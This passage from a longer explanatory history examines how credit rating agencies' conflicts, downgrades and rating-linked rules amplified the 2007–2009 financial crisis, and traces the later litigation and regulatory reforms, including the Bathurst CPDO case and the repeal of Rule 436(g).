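The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays on different grounds. It points out that even among RMBS and CDOs, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years than those with lower ratings. If issuers had simply bought their ratings, this ranking should not have held. That is good evidence against the crudest accusations, but capital rules and investment mandates also relied on ratings to indicate how likely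 a security was to default. Banks needed only one-fifth as much capital for AAA securities as for BBB, so losses on AAA securities could leave a bank short of capital even though BBB securities did worse.

Honest error and biased judgement also affected the same ratings. A CDO whose AAA tranche matched the model exactly would still have been fragile, because the model underestimated how often mortgage pools would fail together. The adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured then made that tranche larger. Their data distinguish the model's result from the agency's adjustments, but can't show whether people approved those adjustments out of greed or misplaced confidence. Jiang and colleagues do much more to isolate the effect of who paid, but they studied corporate bonds in the 1970s, where the effect was a fifth of a rating category.

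Shared optimism about housing probably explains most of why the error was so large. Fees do more to explain why the agencies were slow to correct it, since S&P left a better mortgage model unfunded and Moody's sidelined a lawyer it knew to be careful. No study has measured how much each contributed. All three large agencies charged issuers throughout the boom, so researchers have no benchmark for mortgage ratings like the one Moody's provided when S&P began charging issuers in 1974.

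## 2007 to 2009: how downgrades forced sales, collateral calls and new capital

In early July 2007, Moody's and S&P were still rapidly rating new mortgage securities. S&P issued more than 1,500 new RMBS ratings in the first week, almost as many as in an average month that spring. On July 10 it warned that it might downgrade 612 subprime RMBS with an original value of $7.35 billion, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. Moody's also acted on July 10, on subprime RMBS originally worth $5.2 billion, downgrading 399 securities.

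### From hundreds of downgrades to thousands

According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P had downgraded 739 RMBS in the first half of 2007 and Moody's about 480, but S&P had spread its downgrades over many days. In January 2007, nearly 10% of subprime borrowers were already behind on their payments, 68% more than a year before.

The July downgrades covered a tiny part of the market. S&P's list of 612 securities came to about 0.35% of the $2.1 trillion of subprime securities that banks underwrote between 2000 and 2007. Those on the list averaged $12 million each, which suggests that many were thin lower tranches. Forced sales of so few securities could hardly have started a worldwide panic. At this stage, the agencies probably moved the market mainly by making investors realise that thousands of similar securities might be next.

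Neither agency gave the Senate investigators a meaningful record of how it had reached its decision, or any analysis of what the downgrades might do to markets. Moody's chief executive said he had known the downgrades were coming but had taken no part in the decision. A UBS banker wrote in an email on July 5 that he had heard Moody's was meeting investment banks and trying to work out when to start and "how much damage they're going to cause", which suggests that Moody's had at least thought about the effects. His account is second-hand, but nothing else in the record explains the timing.

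CDO ratings depended on the ratings of the RMBS inside them, so most CDO downgrades came later. In October Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities with an original value of $10 billion. In December it downgraded another $14 billion and warned that it might downgrade $105 billion more. The agencies downgraded structured securities more than 2,000 times in November alone, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a 2009 study by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 subprime RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities. Their original value was about $534 billion, more than 70 times that of its July list.

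Some AAA ratings lasted only a few months. In April 2007 both agencies gave AAA ratings to three tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a deal of about $1.5 billion. Six months later most of the deal's tranches were junk, and in 2008 the tranches once rated AAA became worthless.

The share of AAA securities that ended up rated junk depended heavily on when they were issued. The table shows these shares as of February 2010 for some of the main types of mortgage.

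| Year of issue | Subprime | Alt-A, adjustable rate | Prime, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 81% | 39% |
| 2006 | 93% | 98% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 96% | 92% |

The last column is surprising because prime borrowers had good credit, yet securities issued in 2007 and backed by their fixed-rate loans were slightly more likely to lose investment grade than subprime securities. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, said that Moody's gave AAA ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them (ThinkAdvisor, *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing*, 2010).

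### Downgrades, write-downs and losses

A downgrade is only a change in an agency's opinion, so these figures don't mean that nine in ten AAA securities failed to pay. An impairment, or write-down, reduces a security's recorded value in the holder's accounts. A realised loss is money the holder never gets back, either because the borrowers didn't pay or because the holder sold the security for less than the purchase price.

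Suppose a bank buys a AAA mortgage security for $100. In 2008 an agency cuts its rating to BB, the market price falls to $60 and the bank writes the security down by $40. If the bank keeps the security and eventually receives $98 of its principal, its realised loss is $2. If a rule or a lender makes it sell at $60, it loses $40, and the buyer gains $38 because the homeowners pay the same amount in both cases.

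Large write-downs therefore don't measure how much borrowers failed to repay. By November 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, AIG had taken write-downs of $33.2 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, and the bond insurer Ambac had taken $11.1 billion. These write-downs were still serious, because a company can run out of capital or lose its lenders' confidence long before the final losses on its securities are known.

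### Higher capital requirements

A downgrade could leave a bank short of capital even if it sold nothing. Under the American rule of 2001, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of AAA tranches. If an agency cut those tranches to BB and the bank had to write them down by 20%, it would lose $20 million of capital and need $12.8 million to hold the remaining $80 million, eight times the original requirement.

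The bank could then sell new shares, lend less or sell assets, all of which are harder when other banks are doing the same. Citigroup raised $7.5 billion from Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund in November 2007, after announcing that it expected large write-downs on mortgage securities. The effect of the ratings is hard to isolate, because falling prices would have reduced Citigroup's capital even if no rule had used ratings. But capital requirements based on ratings made the shortage worse for banks that held downgraded tranches.

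### Forced sales of downgraded bonds

The best evidence that downgrades forced investors to sell comes from insurers' holdings of ordinary corporate bonds. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, studied 1,179 bonds that fell from investment grade to junk between 2001 and 2005. American insurers owned about a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, but regulators either limited their holdings of junk or required much more capital for it. So when a bond fell to junk, many of its owners had reason to sell at once, and other insurers had reason not to buy it.

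The researchers matched insurers' individual trades with measures of their financial strength. Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell a bond soon after its downgrade, even after allowing for other differences between companies and bonds. In the first three weeks, the median bond's price fell by over 11% more than general movements in the bond market would explain, but it had recovered most of that fall by the sixteenth week. An insurer that sold $10 million of such a bond near the bottom gave up about $1.1 million, most of which it would have recovered by keeping the bond for four months.

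If the price had fallen only because the downgrade revealed bad news about the company, it should have stayed down, but it recovered. The size of the fall also depended on who owned the bond. Over the first five weeks, the median fall was more than 14% for bonds held by insurers with little spare capital, but less than 8% for bonds held by insurers with plenty. News about the issuer can't easily explain this difference, since it should matter equally whoever owns the bond.

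Ellul and colleagues also looked at bonds that agencies had downgraded to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. These downgrades were bad news too, but insurers were under no special pressure to sell, and the bonds' prices did not rebound in the same way. Prices also did not rebound that way after very large sales unrelated to ratings. These comparisons are strong evidence that the rules caused part of the fall.

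However, nobody can observe a bond's true value, so Ellul and colleagues had to infer it from later prices. An earlier study by Ambrose, Cai and Helwege had also found that insurers' sales around downgrades were small compared with what they owned. Ellul and colleagues reply that even modest sales can move the price of a bond that few people want to buy.

Ellul and colleagues' sample ends two years before the crisis and contains no mortgage securities. But in the version published in 2011, they report that the price effects seemed larger when insurers were in difficulty and other potential buyers were short of capital. Both conditions held in 2008, when there were also far more downgrades.

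Some American states let insurers keep downgraded securities on their books without recognising the full fall in market value. A later study of the crisis by Ellul, Jotikasthira, Lundblad and a co-author found that insurers in those states were less likely to sell downgraded asset-backed securities. To improve their capital, they instead sold unrelated bonds that had risen in value. This passed the pressure on to other markets, so a downgrade could also harm bonds whose own ratings had not changed.

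The Senate investigators wrote that investors had to sell mortgage securities that lost investment grade, but their chapter on the downgrades gives no total for these sales. They also wrote that the market froze and then collapsed. Even investors whose mandates required a sale needed buyers, so many holders probably kept securities they would otherwise have sold.

### Money market funds

Money market funds could hold only short-term debt with high ratings. If a security stopped qualifying, the SEC's rule generally required a fund to sell it as soon as an orderly sale was possible, unless the fund's directors found that selling would hurt investors. But directors who kept a downgraded security risked a rush of withdrawals if investors heard about it, so they had good reason to sell. Some fund managers bought troubled debt from their own funds at full price to protect investors from a loss.

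The worst run on these funds began in September 2008, after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy while it still had an investment-grade rating from all three large agencies. The Reserve Primary Fund owned $785 million of Lehman's debt. The day after the filing, the fund's shares were worth less than the $1 that savers expected to withdraw, and investors rushed to take money out of similar funds. The harm came from a rating that stayed too high, rather than from a downgrade, because it had let the fund keep the debt until Lehman went bankrupt.

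### The bond insurers

A bond insurer promises to pay investors if an issuer defaults. For decades MBIA and Ambac had mainly insured the bonds of American towns and states, which paid for the insurance so that their bonds could carry the insurer's AAA rating. Both companies later insured mortgage securities too. When the agencies downgraded the insurers, many municipal bonds also lost their AAA ratings, although the finances of the towns that had issued them had not changed.

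MBIA also sold guaranteed investment contracts, in which a customer deposits cash and receives a fixed return. Many of these contracts had rating triggers, which let customers demand their money back early or ask for collateral if MBIA's insurance company lost its high rating, even if MBIA had not missed a payment.

S&P cut MBIA's insurance company from AAA to AA on June 5, 2008. Two weeks later Moody's cut it by five notches, to A2. MBIA announced it would need $2.9 billion for contracts that customers might terminate and about $4.5 billion for collateral (Insurance Journal, 2008). The total was nearly half of the $15.2 billion in assets that MBIA said it had available.

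To raise the money, MBIA sold about $4 billion of investments during the quarter. It said on its earnings call that the changes had produced $306 million of losses that it would have avoided if it could have held the investments to maturity. Most of these had already appeared in its accounts as unrealised losses, so its reported equity fell only a little, but MBIA could no longer recover them if prices rose.

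MBIA survived because it had enough assets to sell. Later in 2008 Moody's was considering another downgrade, and a cut of several notches could have required up to $7.9 billion in termination payments. By then MBIA had set aside $8.1 billion in cash and government securities, according to The Bond Buyer's *MBIA Says It Can Cover GIC Termination Payments*. Its managers thought they could not predict what the agencies would require next, so they had decided to hold enough safe assets to withstand any rating. Ambac estimated that its equivalent portfolio did not have enough to cover its collateral requirements.

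### AIG

AIG's financial products unit had sold credit default swaps on the safest tranches of mortgage CDOs. The buyer of such a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the named security suffers losses. Besides the ratings, the unit relied on a model of the CDOs' likely losses built by Gary Gorton, an academic economist. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the model gave 99.85% confidence that the owners of the tranches AIG had insured would never suffer a real economic loss.

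The model estimated whether the CDOs would eventually pay, but AIG's contracts also required the company to put up cash long before anyone could know. The amount depended on the CDOs' market prices and on credit ratings, including AIG's own. AIG could therefore have run out of money even if the model had been right about every CDO.

Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion CDO tranche under a contract with a rating trigger, and the tranche's price falls by 30%. While AIG is rated AA, it does not have to post collateral for the first 10 percentage points of the fall, so it owes $200 million. If its rating drops to A, it must cover the whole fall and owes $300 million, even though the tranche's price has not fallen any further.

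Market prices drove the first collateral calls on AIG. Goldman Sachs asked it for $1.8 billion in late July 2007, more than a year before AIG's rating fell far enough to threaten the company. AIG disputed Goldman's price for the CDOs, but the contracts did not let it refuse merely because it expected the tranches to pay in full. By September 2008 AIG had posted many billions of dollars. On September 15, the day Lehman failed, all three agencies downgraded AIG, and its counterparties were entitled to more collateral than it could raise. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

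AIG's rating still mattered after the rescue. Critics asked why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had paid AIG's swap counterparties in full instead of making them accept a loss. Two New York Fed officials told a congressional panel that the agencies would have treated anything less than full payment as a selective default and downgraded AIG again, which might have left many of AIG's insurance companies unable to write new business (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). The officials were defending an unpopular decision and may have exaggerated. But if they believed what they said, the agencies' likely reaction limited the choices of a central bank with far more money than any rating agency.

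### What investors eventually lost

AAA securities backed directly by mortgages performed much better than their lowered ratings implied. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, traced the payments on private residential mortgage-backed securities issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% of their principal. AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well, although the agencies had downgraded more than 90% of those issued in 2006 and 2007 to junk.

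The small losses don't prove that a junk rating was unreasonable in 2009. S&P and Fitch mainly grade the chance of default, so a security that is almost certain to lose just 1% of its principal can deserve a very low grade. The agencies were also rating these securities while house prices were still falling, and later support from the government and the Federal Reserve, including very low interest rates, probably reduced the losses.

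They also do not show that the AAA ratings were accurate. Moody's benchmark for an Aaa security was an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years. An average loss of 2.3% is more than a thousand times as large, and the longer period it covers accounts for little of the difference. An investor who held on to the securities might still consider 2.3% tolerable in the worst housing collapse since the Depression.

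CDOs did far worse. *Collateral Damage* (Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams, 2011) identified 727 CDOs of asset-backed securities, worth $641 billion in total, issued between 1999 and 2007. It estimated that write-downs would reach $420 billion, or 65% of that value, and that more than 70% of those write-downs had already happened. The 65% covers all tranches, while Ospina and Uhlig's 2.3% covers only those rated AAA, but losses of that size must have reached deep into the senior tranches.

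They also found that banks had put about 5,500 BBB subprime securities into CDOs some 37,000 times, either directly or through swaps that referred to them. This repetition turned $64 billion of BBB securities into $140 billion of CDO assets. A single bad security could therefore cause losses in many CDOs, with total losses well above the amount homeowners had borrowed through it.

Forced selling did the most harm where a security's borrowers eventually paid. A holder who had to sell a AAA subprime RMBS in 2008 probably gave up money that a buyer later collected by holding it. For many CDO tranches, the downgrade was correct, and an owner who sold early may have been lucky.

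### How much the ratings caused

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made the strongest claim about the downgrades. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, states that they were, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". The subcommittee's press release omitted the "perhaps" and called them the most immediate cause. The report's formal finding is more cautious and states that the downgrades contributed to the crisis.

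Edward Sweeney, a spokesman for S&P, replied that the downgrades "reflected the unprecedented deterioration in credit quality, but were not a cause of it", according to Insurance Journal (2011). He was right that a downgrade does not make a homeowner miss a payment, and the subcommittee partly agreed. Its press release attributed the downgrades to soaring mortgage delinquencies and falling prices. But his reply does not answer the charge about the effects of the downgrades. Worsening loans can explain why Moody's downgraded MBIA, but MBIA owed billions in June 2008 because its contracts tied its obligations to that rating.

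The July 10 downgrades sped up a decline that had already begun, which counts against treating that date as the start of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that an index based on BBB mortgage securities fell in November 2006, after the agencies put parts of a single deal on watch, and again in December, after two lenders closed. These falls suggest that even a small rating action could move prices, but that investors also reacted to other news. By June 2007, two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage securities were in serious trouble.

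The commission's majority mainly blamed the original high ratings, which could have been essential to the crisis even if the downgrades had done no extra damage. The Senate's claim is harder to defend, because mortgage losses would eventually have become obvious even without downgrades.

Three of the commission's four dissenting members, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, agreed with the majority that ratings had contributed to the crisis. One of their ten essential causes was that failures in rating and securitisation had turned bad mortgages into toxic assets. They put more weight than the majority on a worldwide credit boom, because countries with different financial rules had housing bubbles too. The fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote separately and blamed American housing policy, which he thought had created the demand for weak loans. If he was right, better ratings would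 have left the underlying cause in place. But his argument does more to explain why lenders made the loans than why a bank with so little capital could own the resulting securities.

No study has modeled the crisis without rating triggers, so the size of their contribution is unknown. Some of the pressure would have remained, because lenders could also demand collateral when market prices fell, as Goldman did with AIG. By July 2007, the agencies could not correct their ratings without doing harm. They could have postponed the rest of the pressure only by keeping ratings they no longer believed, and pension funds and insurers would have gone on buying bad securities as safe ones.

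## 2008 to 2017: whether an opinion can be held to account in court

Investors who lost money on AAA securities could sue the agencies that had rated them, but American law protected rating agencies better than it protected accountants or the banks that sold the securities. Much of that protection rested on the idea that a rating is only an opinion. After 2008 several courts became less willing to treat this as a complete defence, though they still did not hold an agency liable merely because its rating was wrong. The claims that made progress concerned whether the agency believed its rating and how it had reached that rating.

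### Protections before the crisis

Credit reporters faced lawsuits from the 1840s onwards. Merchants sued the Mercantile Agency and its rivals for libel after being described as poor risks, and the agencies replied that a report was a privileged communication with a subscriber. Verheij (2021), in *Credit rating agency liability in Europe*, reports that judges rejected this argument in an early case against Lewis Tappan but accepted it in later cases. Subscribers who sued because they had relied on an inaccurate report also lost if the agency had taken reasonable care. In the 1870s, legislators in four states proposed making the agencies liable for losses from inaccurate reports. The Dun Agency, the Mercantile Agency's successor, opposed the bills, and none became law.

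Modern agencies relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and compared a rating to a newspaper editorial. Some judges agreed. Under that view, a person who sues over a rating may have to prove that the agency knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which is much harder than proving carelessness. After Orange County, California, went bankrupt in 1994, it sought about $2 billion from S&P and settled for $140,000. The protection was never absolute, because other judges refused to treat agencies as journalists.

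A second protection applied to public offerings. A company that sells securities to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. An accountant or other expert whose work it includes must consent in writing, and may then have to show that it investigated reasonably. The SEC's Rule 436(g), adopted in 1982, exempted NRSROs' ratings from these requirements. NRSRO status therefore gave an agency some immunity from lawsuits as well as guaranteed demand.

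The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 barred the SEC from influencing ratings or the methods used to produce them. The SEC could punish an agency for violating its own disclosed procedures, but could not order it to replace a bad model. The act also left Rule 436(g) in place and gave investors no new right to sue.

### What American courts decided about "mere opinion"

The first important ruling from the crisis came in September 2009. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors had bought top-rated notes from Cheyne Finance, a structured investment vehicle (a company that borrows short-term to buy longer-term securities). Cheyne collapsed in 2007, and the investors sued. Moody's and S&P asked Judge Shira Scheindlin in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that their ratings were protected opinions.

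She let the fraud claim proceed. Cheyne had offered its notes privately, and she held that ratings an agency gives to a select group of investors do not have the protection of ratings it publishes to the public. She also held that an opinion can be fraudulent if the speaker doesn't believe it or has no factual basis for it. A federal court in Ohio had reasoned similarly a year earlier, in litigation over the health-care finance company National Century.

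The distinction between private and public ratings helps investors in structured products, which banks often sold to a limited number of institutions. It helps buyers of ordinary company bonds much less, because anyone can read those bonds' ratings. In 2013 the parties in the Cheyne case settled before trial on undisclosed terms.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had put $1.3 billion into three such vehicles, including Cheyne. Their holdings were confidential, so even an outside investor with enough staff could not check the ratings. CalPERS sued for negligent misrepresentation, which requires proof that the agency had no reasonable grounds for believing what it said, but not that it lied. In 2014 a California appeals court let the claim proceed. The court accepted that a rating is an opinion about the future, but treated it as a professional opinion from someone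 with better information than the listener, which the law has long allowed people to sue over. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in 2015, and Moody's for $130 million in 2016.

The US Justice Department took a different approach in February 2013, when it sued S&P for $5 billion under a civil fraud provision of the 1989 law that had barred savings institutions from holding junk bonds. S&P had told the public that its ratings were independent and objective. The department alleged that this was a lie because S&P was adjusting its methods to protect its business.

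S&P answered that such claims were "puffery", the legal term for boasts too vague for any sensible buyer to rely on, such as an advertisement promising the best coffee in town. This argument was awkward for S&P because its defenders had always said that its reputation for independence kept it honest. Judge David Carter rejected the argument in July 2013. He reasoned that S&P had described specific policies for keeping business interests out of its ratings, and that a court can test whether a company followed its own policies. S&P also argued that it could not have deceived large banks that knew the mortgage market as well as it did. Carter asked whether S&P meant that its ratings had added nothing of value.

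| Settlement | Amount | Recipients | What the agency acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, February 2015 | $1.375 billion | Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia | Decisions about updating its models had taken account of the effect on its business with issuers |
| Moody's, January 2017 | $864 million | Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia | It had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some securities, without a general announcement |

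Neither Moody's nor S&P admitted breaking the law. S&P also withdrew its allegation that the government had sued in revenge for its 2011 downgrade of American government debt. The two settlements came to about $2.24 billion, a little over a third of the three agencies' combined revenue in 2007. The companies could afford that, and settling spared them a verdict that later investors could have cited. No American court decided after a trial that a crisis-era mortgage rating was fraudulent or negligent.

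### Constant proportion debt obligations

One trial, in Australia, did reach a verdict. It concerned the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product unrelated to mortgages that the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented in 2006. The CPDO paid unusually high interest for a AAA security by selling insurance against defaults by the companies in two credit indices, one American and one European. Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, accepted a witness's description of the CPDO as "grotesquely complicated".

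The basic bet is simpler than that suggests. An investor puts in $10 million, and the CPDO sells insurance on up to 15 times as much debt, or $150 million. If the insurance costs 0.36% a year (the "spread"), it brings in $540,000 a year, or 5.4% of the investor's money. But if the spread then rises by 0.1 percentage points, the CPDO has sold its insurance too cheaply. On contracts with about five years to run, the loss is roughly:

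0.1% × 5 years × $150 million = $750,000

This is 7.5% of the investor's money, even though no company has defaulted. After losses, the CPDO sold more insurance, up to the limit of 15 times, which was a bet that spreads would fall back to normal. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler who doubles his bets after losing. If the CPDO made enough money within ten years, it stopped taking risks and paid the investors in full. If its assets fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and the investors lost nearly everything.

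### Moody's coding error

Moody's also rated CPDOs Aaa. In early 2007 one of its analysts discovered a programming error that had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches. According to the SEC's 2010 investigation report, a Moody's rating committee in Europe then voted against lowering the ratings, partly because members worried about the company's reputation. Investors learned of the error only when the *Financial Times* reported it in May 2008.

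Moody's knew that the model's output was wrong and kept the rating based on it, whereas the weak assumptions about house prices were a matter of judgement. The SEC did not sue, because it doubted that American courts had jurisdiction over decisions a committee had made in Europe.

### How S&P reached AAA

To get a AAA rating from S&P, a CPDO had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how the agency would run the test. It found inputs that let the CPDO pass, then pressed S&P to adopt them.

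| Input | Market evidence | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's first AAA rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at the start | About 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Long-term average spread | A little over half of ABN Amro's figure | 1.00% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% |
| Volatility of spreads | About 28% | 25% | 15% |

S&P's committee thought a long-term spread of 1% was too high. In the model, a high long-term spread helped the CPDO because it raised income from selling insurance without raising the assumed number of defaults, even though spreads actually rise when investors expect more defaults. The committee therefore chose a lower spread but paired it with volatility of 15%, which ABN Amro had wrongly told S&P was the historical average. S&P could easily have calculated the true figure but did not. If S&P had extended the low spread from one year to two, the CPDO would have failed the test. Jagot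 found no rational reason for choosing one year except that it produced a AAA rating.

Another input was an assumed gain each time the CPDO replaced its contracts. Without that gain, the rating would have dropped from AAA to below investment grade. Downgrades of companies between replacements would have reduced the gain. When potential investors asked whether S&P had allowed for such downgrades, ABN Amro decided not to ask S&P, for fear of opening "a can of worms".

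S&P already knew much of this when it rated the notes that Australian councils bought. On October 31, 2006, it gave AAA to an issue called Rembrandt 2006-3 without modelling it, on the ground that it copied an earlier one. S&P had already concluded that 15% volatility was too low, and spreads had fallen to 0.294%. Either change alone would have made the notes fail. S&P's senior analyst on the product wrote of its CPDO ratings that "they had nothing to do with the model!"

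### The Bathurst judgments

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which managed money for councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of these notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. The AAA rating was decisive for LGFS and for every council. Spreads rose from mid-2007, and in February 2008 S&P cut the notes to BBB+. That was still investment grade, but LGFS's policy did not let it keep notes rated that low, so it sold them to its parent company and lost nearly A$16 million. The councils kept theirs until October, when the notes closed and paid back less than 10% of their money.

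In November 2012 the Federal Court of Australia held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS liable. It rejected the "mere opinion" defence because a AAA rating makes two statements. The rating states that, in S&P's opinion, the borrower's capacity to pay is extremely strong, and it implies that S&P reached this opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. Nobody can guarantee that a borrower will pay, but a judge can check the agency's files to see whether it had reasonable grounds and took reasonable care. Justice Jagot found that both statements were false and that S&P had known this. The court also rejected S&P's arguments based on its disclaimers and on the councils' alleged carelessness, as CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency* reports.

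S&P had no contract with the investors, who had paid it nothing. On appeal it accepted that the rating was flawed but argued that it owed them no duty of care. Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, set out its main arguments. S&P argued that its liability would have no limit because anyone could read a rating. The appeal judges replied that it knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, which allowed at most 80 investors. S&P also argued that the investors could have protected themselves, but the judges found that neither LGFS nor the councils could have reproduced its analysis or second-guessed its result. Although S&P had no contract with the investors, ABN Amro had hired it precisely so that the bank could show them the rating.

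The court dismissed the appeal in June 2014. It also made each of the three defendants liable for all of the councils' losses instead of a third each, according to SBS's *Councils win GFC compensation appeal*. A council could therefore recover its full loss from any one of them.

Under the court's reasoning, an agency that had modelled the notes competently and still been wrong would have had a good defence, so the ruling doesn't "turn predictions about the future into guarantees", as S&P had warned it would. Clarke and Edwards raise a more serious objection, that the ruling lets investors recover money after making no attempt to judge the risk themselves. They suggest that an investor who can't assess a product should pay an adviser who can. That protects the investor only if the adviser does some independent work. Two of the councils had contracts with LGFS for advice and the rest had trusted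 it for years, but LGFS had relied on the same AAA rating.

As of 2014, Bathurst was the only case in a common law country (one where judges build on earlier decisions) in which investors had won such a judgment over a crisis-era rating. Lawyers expected it to influence courts in other common law countries but not in the United States, according to *S&P court loss in Australia unlikely to spark rival claims*. The ruling is also limited because the judges could count the possible buyers of one issue of notes, which they could not have done for a large company's rating, on which thousands of loans, mandates and capital calculations may depend.

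### The repeal of Rule 436(g)

Congress tried to settle the matter by statute. Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, repealed Rule 436(g), effective July 22, 2010. After that, an issuer that wanted to include a rating in its registration statement needed the agency's written consent, which exposed the agency to liability under Section 11.

S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS refused to consent to issuers including their ratings. Issuers of most securities could leave the rating out, but the SEC's Regulation AB required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose it if the sale depended on getting one, as it usually did. Those issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent.

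Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans the day before the repeal took effect, and another issuer did the same, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The next day, Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, announced that the SEC's staff would let issuers omit ratings for six months, and Ford then went ahead with the sale. In November the staff extended the relief indefinitely in a second letter to Ford.

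Tom Deutsch of the American Securitization Forum, an industry body, later said the change had forced "the complete shut down" of the securitisation market. The freeze affected registered public offerings. Because the SEC acted within a day or so, it is hard to know how long the agencies would have held out. The Massachusetts attorney general objected that the SEC had other options, such as recognising new agencies willing to accept liability (summarised in Hamilton 2011). That might have worked in time, but a new agency could not have replaced the big three in a week, and it would have needed investors' trust.

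The relief removed the agencies' Section 11 liability by letting issuers leave ratings out of the prospectus, the only place it applied. Issuers still bought ratings, and investors with rating-based mandates still needed them. The agencies therefore lost no business by refusing consent and had no reason to give it later.

This suggests that an adviser whose advice is required by a market's rules can refuse liability and leave the regulator to deal with the consequences, mainly when the liability arrives late and refusing it doesn't lose the adviser customers. Public companies must also have their accounts audited, but auditors routinely accept Section 11 liability. An auditor that refused consent would lose the client, because the accounts can't go into the registration statement without that consent. Auditors have also worked under this liability since 1933 and can build it into their fees.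 Congress imposed it on rating agencies decades after the market had come to depend on them, and the SEC then let them keep selling ratings without accepting it.

In July 2011, the House Financial Services Committee voted 31 to 19 for a bill to restore Rule 436(g) (Treasury & Risk, *House Panel Backs Axing Rating Liability*, 2011). The bill died without passing (LegiScan, *US HB1539*, 2011), although Verheij treats it as law. Section 939G therefore stayed in force, with almost no practical effect on these securities. In January 2022, ten organisations and individuals called on the SEC to reverse the exemption, which they said contradicted the plain words of the statute (Americans for Financial Reform, 2022).

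Dodd-Frank also made it somewhat easier to sue agencies for securities fraud. An investor could now base a claim on facts that strongly suggested the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it was rating. This is still hard to show at the start of a case, when the evidence is in the agency's files. In 2011, a federal appeals court in New York closed another possible route to liability when it held that agencies were not underwriters of mortgage securities merely because they had helped banks structure them.

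De Bruyne (*Willamette Law Review*, 2015) argues that the threat of lawsuits is the best available way to make ratings accurate. Issuers gave agencies no reason to pay for better data, but the threat of lawsuits would give them one. However, investors usually sue over ratings that were too high, so an agency that feared lawsuits might rate everything a little too low. When a rule depends on ratings, ratings that are too low also cost issuers and investors money.

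### The European Union's liability article

The European Union added liability to its regulation of rating agencies in 2013. Article 35a lets an investor or issuer claim damages if an agency broke one of the regulation's listed requirements, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating. The claimant needs no contract with the agency. Verheij calls the article a major breakthrough, given how long American agencies had escaped liability. It applies only to ratings from June 2013 onwards, so it does not cover the ratings that securities received during the boom.

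Investors have hardly used it, and no award of damages under it is publicly known. The conditions for a claim explain much of this. A claimant has to identify a particular breach inside the agency and show that the breach changed the rating, usually without access to the agency's records. National law decides what terms such as "gross negligence" mean, so the same claim might succeed in one country and fail in another. Highly rated securities also haven't failed on the scale of 2007 and 2008 again, so fewer investors have had losses to sue over.

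The investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably or with due care. The same regulation requires financial institutions to make their own credit assessments and not to depend mechanically on ratings. A fund that bought a bond only because its mandate allowed bonds with that rating would struggle to meet this condition. Failing to check a rating may therefore defeat a claim under Article 35a, even though the Australian councils won partly because they could not have checked the AAA rating.

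## 2009 to 2026: taking ratings out of the rules, and what came back

Lawsuits could make an agency pay for a bad rating, but they left in place the rules that made investors depend on ratings. Reformers could also improve the agencies' incentives so that ratings became more accurate, or take ratings out of the rules so that a wrong one did less damage. Coffee wrote in *Ratings Reform* (2011) that few disinterested observers doubted that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest had helped to make the crisis worse, but many of the choices about reform had not yet been made.

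Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC choose the agency that gave each structured security its first rating, so that a bank could no longer take a deal to whichever agency was most generous. The Senate passed his amendment in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC never set up the board, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

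Congress went further with the second option, removing references to ratings from the rules. Its success depended partly on why the agencies had authority. If Partnoy was right that much of a rating's value came from regulation, removing the references should have weakened the agencies. If investors used ratings because they trusted them or because everyone else used them, they would keep using them even when no rule required it.

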